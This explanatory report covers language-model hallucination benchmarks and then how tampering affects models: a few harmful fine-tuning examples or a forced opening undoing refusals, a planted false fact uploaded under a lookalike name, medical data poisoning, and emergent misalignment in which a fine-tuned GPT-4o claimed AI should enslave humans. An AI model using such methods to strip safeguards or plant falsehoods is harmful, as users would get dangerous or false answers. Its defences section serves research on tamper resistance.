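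Open-weight and closed models overlap in these results. When the index launched, the open Llama 3.1 405B did well on it, despite ranking below the leaders on most general tests, while OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b did badly because it guessed so often. Second-hand reports of the mid-2026 results give hallucination rates of 28% for the open GLM-5.2, 86% for the closed GPT-5.5 and 94% for the open DeepSeek V4 Pro. If those are right, the two open models differ more from each other than either does from GPT-5.5.

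GPT-5.5 also combines a high hallucination rate with a great deal of knowledge. In April 2026, its 57% accuracy was the highest Artificial Analysis had measured. A hallucination rate of 86% on the remaining questions would mean about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, much like model A above.

### Long answers with citations

HalluHard is closer to how people use chat assistants. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The test depends on the sources a model cites for its claims, except in programming, where citations are less common.

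A judging model checks individual claims against their sources, opening the full text where necessary. A claim fails if its source can't be found, is the wrong one, or doesn't support what the tested model attributes to it. A true claim with an invented citation therefore counts as a hallucination, which partly explains the high rates. In programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and the whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains even one.

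Fan and colleagues tested models that were current at the end of 2025. These are some of the average rates:

| | Weights | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Closed | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 61.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Chat) | Open | 75.8% | – |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | Open | 77.1% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 79.5% | – |
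| Kimi K2-thinking | Open | 80.1% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 85.1% | – |

Here the open models did clearly worse than the best closed ones, but about as well as the small closed ones. The gap was narrower on research questions, where DeepSeek failed on 90% of claims and Gemini 3 Pro on 84%, than in programming, where they failed on 68% and 32% of responses. The open models were tested only without search, because their APIs didn't have it built in.

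Search helped models find real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad citation from 39% to 7%, but 30% of its claims still didn't match the source, as did 52% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. The models often couldn't open PDFs of research papers, so they may have cited papers whose details they had never seen. Search also made GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 slightly worse in programming.

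Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Error rates generally rose with each turn in the three subjects that required citations. They fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

These figures depend on an automatic judge. When Fan and colleagues compared it with two people on about 120 claims, it agreed with them 97% of the time on whether a reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. The judge is reliable enough to separate a rate of 30% from one of 60%, but differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

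### Why the rankings differ

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 change places between the two tests. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku has by far the lower hallucination rate, and on HalluHard it has the higher one. Most of the reversal comes from what each rate divides by:

| | AA-Omniscience: right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | 64.8% |
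| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | 79.5% |

Haiku can answer far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5, but it declines most of the ones it can't answer, so its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is low. HalluHard calculates the rate over only the claims a model makes, and gives no credit for claims it leaves out. When AA-Omniscience answers are counted in roughly the same way (fourth column), the two models' rates are almost equal.

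The remaining gap probably reflects the form of the answer. A detailed explanation with citations gives a model many opportunities to invent something, and a model that knows less has more to invent. A model can answer a short question with "I don't know", and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often when asked short factual questions instead.

Measured confabulation rates also depend on the questions asked. Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about artworks and research papers the researchers had invented, and more likely to confabulate about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave enough of a trace in a model's training to encourage a guess. This fits Anthropic's finding that a partly familiar name can suppress Claude's default refusal. A test that uses only invented items could therefore make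 a model look more reliable than it is.

*HalluWorld* (2026) ranks the models differently again. It checks their statements against a known artificial world, so the results don't depend on recall of real-world facts. On its hardest grid-world tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had the lowest error rate at 15.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 17.8%. GPT-5.5 is therefore among the best models at interpreting a situation correctly but, if the second-hand figure is right, among the worst at declining to answer when it lacks a fact. Choosing a model to summarise documents requires a different test from choosing one to answer questions from memory.

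### What developers report

Developers usually publish how much a new model has improved, measured on questions of their own. OpenAI's claims for its ChatGPT models in 2026 have been large:

| Model | Reported improvement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | About 27% fewer hallucinations with web search, 20% fewer without | Earlier model |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts | GPT-5.3 Instant |
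| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62% fewer responses with a factual error, on similar subjects | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% fewer responses with a factual error, on similar subjects | GPT-5.5 Instant |

The figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026), Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) and OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. They suggest steady progress, but they cannot meaningfully be multiplied together because the test questions may differ, and the May figure counts claims while the later ones count responses with at least one error.

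The error rate per claim and the error rate per response can fall by different amounts. If a model's responses each contain 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, about 64% of responses will contain an error. Halving the error rate per claim to 2.5% still leaves an error in about 40% of responses, which is a 38% reduction. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain. A 62% reduction could be from 50% of responses to 19%, or from 5% to about 2%.

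The reported improvement varies with the choice of prompts, even within one announcement. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer inaccurate claims on the high-stakes prompts, but 37.3% fewer in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

Outside researchers have complained that they can't tell how OpenAI produces some of its numbers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI doesn't always explain its evaluations properly in the technical report for GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, including its internal hallucination benchmark. OpenAI also noted in its announcement that the scores were the highest at any level of reasoning effort, so users who run the model at a different level may get different results.

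### An update that increased errors

An update can also make a closed model less accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae (2026), citing OpenAI's addendum to the model's safety report, reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

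The size of the increase is unclear, because OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, without figures. It did give figures for health questions:

| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
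| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Training a model towards a new style may also have changed when it answers and how carefully, which could explain the decline, though the published results can't confirm this. A penalty for leaving things out doesn't fully explain it, because the main HealthBench score takes length into account. Shorter answers alone wouldn't be expected to cause it either, since they normally contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

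The change affected people on the free and Go plans and people who use ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only after using up their allowance of the main model, so the people with the least choice of model got the one that made more errors. OpenAI sometimes lets customers delay a change. For example, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it in May.

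### What providers and users can do about errors

The provider of a closed model can improve the whole system, most clearly by adding search. On a test that asks for biographies, GPT-5-thinking's error rate was 3.7% without browsing. With browsing, it was 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. None of the five models in that chart had an error rate above 5.7% on any of the three tests. Without browsing, the worst of seven models reached 37.7% on the biographies. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to better use of the sources it finds. A provider can also run separate software that checks answers before anyone sees them.

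Someone who runs an open-weight model can do all of this too, but has to assemble and maintain the parts, which includes choosing a search service, deciding which passages to give the model, and testing whether the answers match them. HalluHard's results suggest that this testing needs the most attention, since a large share of claims were unsupported even with the providers' own search systems.

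Users of open-weight models can read the model's activations with tools such as Goodfire's probes for false claims. They can also test a new version before switching to it, which free users of GPT-6 Luna couldn't do.

Open weights also give users complete control over decoding, the step in which software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. A common setting is temperature, which determines how often the software picks a less likely token. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates stayed much the same at different temperatures, so changing this setting seems to do little to reduce confabulation. Reading the probabilities is more useful, because a confidence filter like the one Terven and colleagues tested depends on them.

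GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also far too large for a personal computer's memory. Willison (2026) puts them at 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights, so even at one byte per weight they would need about 750 and 1,700 gigabytes. Qwen 3.8 27B would need about 27 gigabytes, and it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, one point below the other two.

That score doesn't mean Qwen 3.8 27B knows nearly as many facts. Jackson and colleagues found that general ability is a poor guide to factual recall or hallucination. Larger models in the same family usually do better on facts, and on HalluHard the average hallucination rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. So a small open model chosen for its reasoning may invent more details about obscure subjects than the large model it nearly matched.

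A small model can still be useful if it reliably recognises gaps in its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like Claude Haiku 4.5, which guess less despite having less knowledge, in systems with search tools, because a model that recognises a gap can look up the answer. But they point out that searching takes some knowledge. A model that misunderstands an acronym in the question may search for the wrong thing and give a well-sourced answer about it.

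## What does tampering do to a model's refusals and to its truthfulness?

Test scores describe a model as its developer released it. Anyone who then fine-tunes the model, edits it or interferes with its computations may end up with one that behaves differently, and its users may not know. These are the main classes of tampering:

| Class | Who does it | What changes | What access it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
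| Harmless fine-tuning | Someone adapting a model to a legitimate task, who weakens its safeguards by accident | The weights | Open weights or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Someone who wants the safeguards gone | The weights | The same |
| Changes to activations | Someone who runs the model and steers its internal computations | The activations | Open weights |
| Editing a fact | Someone who wants one particular false answer | A small part of the weights | Open weights |
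| Data poisoning | Someone who gets false or harmful text into the training data | The weights, through training | None to the model itself |

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, call the first class accidental tampering, and call tampering malicious when the person intends the harm. They count tampering as successful only if the model also keeps most of its general ability, because a damaged model that agrees to everything may be of little use.

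Outsiders can't access the activations of a closed model, but its developer can. Anthropic's researchers edited Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, without changing any weights, and made it confabulate that Michael Batkin plays chess instead of abstaining. Closed models are more exposed to fine-tuning than to activation edits if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service.

### Refusals after a little fine-tuning

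By 2023, developers were using thousands or even millions of examples to train models to refuse harmful requests. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ten examples could undo much of this work. They fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the percentages of responses that got a 5:

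| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 examples with no harmful content, written to weaken refusals | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

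(The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each set. The third row gives the highest rate for each model.)

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and Llama-2 needed only five updates to its weights. None of the test requests were in the fine-tuning data, so the models had become more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

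The last two rows matter to far more people, since most of those who fine-tune a model mean no harm. A school that adapts a model for its pupils has little reason to test whether the new version will help with fraud. Harmless fine-tuning also did some of its worst damage on requests about fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning, so a quick check on other subjects could miss the problem.

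Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data only partly helped. With 1,000 of them added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after fine-tuning was 22.1% instead of 31.8%. With 100 of them added to the 100 harmful examples, it was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above the 1.8% before fine-tuning.

Both models are now obsolete, but the weakness persists. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective form of tampering for each of the 21 open-weight models in their main comparison.

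### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A refusal can depend on very few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that refusal training changes these opening tokens but little else in the answer.

The base version of Llama-2, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When software started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Because of the text they were trained on, base models already tend to continue an apology like this with a refusal, so a developer can make one appear safe by teaching it only the opening.

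The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest once that opening is in place:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.8. The probability of the full answer is then 0.4. If refusal training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.0008. But if anything restores the opening, the model will still complete the answer with probability 0.8.

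Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B gave to each token of a harmful answer, and found that they differed most over the first few tokens. The chat version continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Ordinary training methods encourage this. People who write examples of good behaviour have no reason to write a response that starts to explain how to make a dangerous virus and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces, so once nearly all its responses to dangerous requests open with an apology, training rarely penalises what would follow a different opening.

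This also helps explain why so little fine-tuning is needed. Training adjusts a model most on the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability, and a model that has learned to refuse assigns very low probability to the first tokens of a harmful answer. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. It would be hard to teach a model a subject like virology in six updates, but this model already had the knowledge it needed, so fine-tuning only had to change how its responses began.

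If this explanation is right, protecting the opening tokens should protect the refusals, and it did. The researchers fine-tuned the same model with a penalty for changing its probabilities over the first five tokens. After 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. After harmless training on summarising conversations, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. The penalty hurt performance more on mathematics, where 37.4% of answers were correct instead of 41.7%. Accidental damage varies a good deal between models. For the chat version of Gemma, the rate of harmful answers never rose above 2.9% after harmless training, even without the penalty.

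The provider of a closed model could apply this penalty to every customer's fine-tuning. With an open model, the person doing the fine-tuning chooses the method, so the penalty protects a careful user from accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the refusals. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after its answer had begun harmfully. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time, but deliberate fine-tuning could still break its safeguards.

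### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate, even when every example is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a closed Google model, and questions about people, places, companies and books.

They first tested what the model knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers, and collected 170 responses to each. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the responses was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. The best-known facts were those for which the model's most probable answer was right every time.

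The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. With half the set unknown, accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. By the time it had memorised the whole set, accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

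Across all the sets, accuracy followed a simple rule fairly closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. Memorising unknown facts that make up half the set should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points, which is close to the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

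When the fine-tuning data contained only unknown facts, the damage was much worse. The model answered 95.6% of the best-known questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after it had memorised the data. The effect also reached seven kinds of question that weren't in the fine-tuning data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model answer wrongly about who founded a company.

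Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. A third remedy kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". After full training, the model gave about 34 right answers and 21 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 39 right and 61 wrong when it was trained on the real answers. Like other training on "I don't know", this greatly reduced wrong answers but also lost a smaller number of right ones.

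Gekhman's team tested a single model. Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in three open models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't, then asked about other facts that it had reliably known. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights:

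| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Other known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Attention layers carry information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Someone who only wants to teach a model a format or style can therefore train just the attention layers and leave its facts almost untouched.

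The researchers used self-distillation to add new facts with less forgetting. They trained the model briefly on facts it already knew, saved a frozen copy, and then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities as it learned the new facts. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without self-distillation, and its accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

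The results were similar with Alpaca, the harmless data that had weakened refusals in 2023. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered the small model's accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation limited the drop to 1.7 points. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's answers at least as helpful.

The two teams explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training a model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it a general habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. The model forgot more as the number of facts about made-up names grew, but it forgot almost nothing when the facts were about random codes, even after a million of them. This is evidence against the first explanation, because a general habit of guessing should have developed in both cases.

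The later team concludes that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

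Interference explains how a model loses facts it had learned. Kaplan and colleagues counted only those losses, so their experiment doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to guess about facts it never learned.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, tested exactly that. They started with the chat versions of two open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which generally admitted ignorance about unfamiliar subjects. They fine-tuned the models on two sets of invented facts and one set of news from the first half of 2025, then asked questions that neither model could answer. People judged whether each response properly acknowledged the lack of knowledge. The table gives the range across the three sets:

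| Method of fine-tuning | Llama3-8B: abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Experience replay | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. When asked about the death Farrell announced that day, Llama answered before fine-tuning that it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, one version answered that a 14-year-old boy had died, and another that Ringo Starr had.

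The fine-tuning was severe, and the models memorised the new facts almost perfectly. Ordinary fine-tuning gave them no practice at declining. Experience replay, which mixes in questions on unfamiliar subjects, preserved much of the abstention. SEAT, the team's own method, leaves 80% of the weights unchanged. It also replaces the names in the fine-tuning examples with invented ones, and penalises the model for responding to these altered examples differently from the original model. The model then learns facts about one person without applying them to people it doesn't know. It still recalled about 99% of ordinary facts correctly, so it wasn't declining every question.

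More typical training also reduces abstention, though less drastically. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared models before and after reasoning fine-tuning, and *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) cites the result as a 24% drop in abstention performance.

A model that stops abstaining may still contain information about which questions it should decline to answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, after which it abstained much less reliably. Just 60 updates on examples of appropriate abstention restored much of the lost behaviour. Even a probe trained on the original model could tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's activations.

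They then tried to repair the model by finding the units most important for abstaining and restoring their weights from before fine-tuning, with a small correction to fit the rest. On a test about concepts that don't exist, the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions rose from 14 to 36 points, but on questions with false premises it shrank from 23 to 18. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed, at 30.3% instead of 30.7%.

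Shen and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they plotted their models' activations, familiar and unfamiliar subjects were clearly separate before fine-tuning and overlapped completely afterwards. The two results may be compatible, because a plot shows only a few dimensions and a probe can use all of them. Shen's models had also memorised facts about invented people, which may reduce the separation between familiar and unfamiliar subjects more than practice at answering questions does.

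If Shi and colleagues are right, abstention is fragile for much the same reason as refusal: later training can remove the response without removing the knowledge behind it. This matters for methods such as TruthRL and RLCR because many people who download an open model will fine-tune it.

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a model already trained with one of these methods and measured how much of the improvement survived. The abstention that Shen and colleagues erased came from the developers' ordinary post-training. Their R-Tuning result isn't a direct test either, since they applied the method during the new fine-tuning rather than before it. These experiments on lost abstention also used only open models, so they don't show what happens when a customer fine-tunes a closed one.

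### Planted falsehoods

Some tampering is meant to make a model less truthful. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five open models to give wrong answers. They then trained probes to tell an honest condition from a dishonest one, and tested them on a different set of questions. Given one example from each condition, the probes for four models ranked the pair correctly at least 99% of the time, and the probe for the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, did so 91% of the time. Before the fine-tuning, the best probes ranked pairs correctly 73% to 84% of the time.

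Someone with the weights might therefore be able to detect this kind of training. But the paper acknowledges that the probes could be picking up traces of the fine-tuning itself, and so might also flag a model fine-tuned honestly.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task, even when the training data contains no false statements. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. When they asked it a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in an open-weight Qwen model.

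The fine-tuned GPT-4o did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, although the fine-tuning data didn't cover those misconceptions. It still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. A model that has become less truthful could therefore still pass a test that only checks refusals. The lower TruthfulQA score doesn't show whether the model was confabulating or lying.

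Data poisoning can introduce falsehoods during training. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced some of the text in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, though they did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Software that compared their answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The researchers trained these fairly small models themselves, so the result doesn't show that any commercial model was trained on poisoned text.

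An edit can be even narrower. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security changed GPT-J-6B, an open model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company reported that the edited model otherwise behaved normally and that its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. The company uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name easily mistaken for the original developer's.

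A tester can send a model a few dozen harmful requests to see whether it has lost its refusals. Prompting reveals a single planted falsehood only if the tester asks about the right fact, and even then the answer looks like an ordinary confabulation.

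## Do defences added after pretraining survive tampering?

Defences added after pretraining rarely survive someone who tries several forms of tampering. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a finished model so that later changes won't bring back harmful answers. They usually report encouraging results from their own tests, but these results usually don't hold up when other researchers test the same methods. The defences help more against weak or accidental tampering, and some greatly reduce the model's general ability.

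Ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they depend mostly on the first few words of an answer. Newer methods try to change more of the model.

### Practising against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, prepare a model for tampering by tampering with it themselves. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful text, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. It looks for the weights θ that minimise:

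λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack.
- H measures the harm that remains after the attack.
- R rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its activations on that text drift from their original values.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

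The model first gets an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. Each round of TAR, called an outer step, then goes as follows:

1. Software copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 inner steps on text about the dangerous subject. A step is one update of the weights.
2. It measures H on the attacked copy and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase H fastest.
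3. It moves the original model's weights, not the copy's, in the opposite direction. In the same update it lowers R, using ordinary text.
4. It discards the copy and starts again. The biology version took 750 rounds.

Suppose the simulated attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.20, where the gradient shows that a slightly higher value would reduce the harm. TAR then raises the original weight, perhaps to 0.51, on the assumption that the same attack would now end near 0.21. This assumption is an approximation, used because tracing the exact effect of the change through all 64 inner steps may not be feasible.

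The choice of H matters a great deal. When the researchers tried making harmful text as improbable as possible for the attacked copy, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead reward the attacked copy for spreading its probabilities evenly over the possible next tokens, so that it can only guess. For refusals, they use the DPO loss to favour a refusal over a harmful answer.

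They tested the knowledge version on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before tampering and its average accuracy after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

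| | Biology: before | After | Chemistry: before | After | Cybersecurity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On average, fine-tuning restored about 86% of the biology accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 17% of what TAR had removed. But TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points.

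The refusal version did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any tampering.

### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM lets the attack go ahead but arranges for it to ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compare two gradients: gₕ, calculated on harmful examples, and gₒ, calculated on ordinary ones. The central term in their training is the cosine of the angle between them:

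cos(gₕ, gₒ) = (gₕ · gₒ) / (|gₕ| × |gₒ|)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and SEAM pushes it towards −1.

A model with only two weights might have gₕ = (3, 4) and gₒ = (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. An attacker who trains on harmful examples with a step size of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). This lowers the loss on harmful examples by about 0.25 and the loss on ordinary ones by about 0.24, so the model becomes more harmful without becoming less useful. If SEAM has turned gₒ to (−4, −3), the same step still lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 but raises the ordinary loss by about 0.24, and each further step does more damage to ordinary performance.

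A short attack might end before it seriously damages the model, so SEAM also makes harmful answers less probable. An attacker then needs more training steps to bring them back. A third loss term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without this term, the model's general ability fell almost to chance.

Lowering the cosine requires working out how each gradient would change if the weights changed. For a model with 7 billion weights, a full table of those effects would have 49 billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effects by changing the weights very slightly, recalculating the gradients and taking the difference. Adding the cosine term makes training take about three times as long.

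Llama-2-7B kept nearly all its ability after this training, with an average score of 50.8 on four general tests instead of 51.6, and it could still learn harmless tasks. In one experiment, the researchers trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and then attacked the model with examples from other categories. Both scores are out of 100:

| Strength of attack | Undefended: harmfulness | General ability | SEAM: harmfulness | General ability |
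|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Medium | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

After the stronger attacks, the model was close to guessing on some of the tests. The weakest attack is more of a problem for SEAM than the researchers acknowledge, because it succeeded by their own standard. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its general ability is above 30. The model's harmfulness after this attack was 11.7, which is still far below that of the undefended model after the same attack.

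Wang and colleagues tried several attacks meant to get round SEAM, and the defence withstood them. They left for future work any attacks that pursue one harmful task while deliberately protecting the model's other abilities, and they lacked the computing power to test very large models.

### Defences that work on activations

Circuit breakers train a model to change the activations that a harmful request produces, pushing them towards a right angle with the original ones. For example, training might change the activations (3, 4) to (4, −3). The cosine between the two is 0, and later layers no longer receive the pattern that led to a harmful answer.

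This defence works against many jailbreaks, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 8.0 for conversation with it in place. But fine-tuning can teach the model other ways to produce the same answer. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

Latent adversarial training is closer to TAR, except that it simulates changes to activations instead of weights. An inner step finds the change δ, within a size limit, that most weakens the model's refusal. An outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway:

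minimise over θ the largest value of loss(θ, δ), for every δ within the limit

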